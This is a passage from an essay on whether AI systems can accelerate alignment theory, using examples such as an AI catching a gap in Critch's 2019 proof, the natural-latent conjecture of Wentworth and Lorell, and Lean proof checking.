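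AI might speed up alignment theory in the same way. Levine reports that Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of open problems in AI safety in a single night in July 2026. Levine then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the problems were open, clearly stated and relevant. While checking, it found a gap in a proof that the AI researcher Andrew Critch had published in 2019. Critch's theorem is about programs that each cooperate if they can find a short enough proof that the other will. Critch corrected one of its assumptions, and other researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean.

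Some alignment researchers doubt that this will help with the hardest part. In an online exchange, *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, one participant thought AI was nowhere near inventing something like logical induction or finding a good way to represent world models. Another thought AI would be useful for technical work if it stopped making up false proofs. Lean largely solves that problem, because it rejects any invalid step. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* estimates that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to solving alignment. On this view, the field mainly lacks the right concepts, and adding capable people or machines doesn't reliably produce them.

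The pessimists' view has some merit. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, but nobody has a statement whose proof would show that an AI system is aligned. A proof checker can't supply one either. Levine gives the example of a tool that correctly proves a weaker claim than the mathematician wanted. If a safety theorem defines "harm" badly, a flawless proof of it could be dangerously reassuring. Logical induction also fits the pessimists' view, since many results followed once its inventors had found the right definition.

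But in alignment theory, choosing definitions and proving theorems haven't been sharply separate. Wentworth and Lorell had two definitions of a natural latent. One allows the latent to be partly random, and the other requires your observations to determine it, at least approximately. Suppose the temperature in a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but each may reveal whether it is above a certain point. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent of the first kind exists, so does one of the second. They offered a prize for a proof and spent most of four months trying to prove the conjecture, during which much of their other work was stuck.

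*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof of the conjecture in its title in August 2025, with a plan to use mostly the deterministic definition from then on. One step later turned out to be invalid, and no new proof was published until a year after the first. For more than a year, the lack of a proof made it harder to choose between the definitions. An AI system that could prove or refute the conjecture in a day would have helped with that choice.

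Bad definitions can also stay in use for a long time because nobody proves what is wrong with them. Hutter showed in the early 2000s that his ideal agent, AIXI, was Pareto optimal, but he and Leike did not prove until 2015 that every other agent is too. If researchers could test the consequences of each proposed definition within hours, they could discard many more definitions.

AI can also help to write definitions. In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, researchers describe giving informal ideas for a paper to an AI system, and the system turned them into precise definitions and statements. The draft had mistakes but was good enough for them to correct. They already knew roughly what they wanted to prove, so this is better evidence that AI can make an idea precise than that it can find the right idea.

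Making theorems easier to prove therefore speeds up the search for definitions, by an amount that depends on how often a bad definition has consequences that someone can recognise as wrong. The problem with Pareto optimality was easy to recognise once it turned out that an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal. Problems with a definition of human values may be much harder to recognise, because people might not understand its consequences or agree about them. Researchers would also still have to find out whether real systems meet a theorem's assumptions. An AI system could prove many more theorems about natural latents, but someone would still have to examine a particular model to learn whether its concept of harm is a natural latent.
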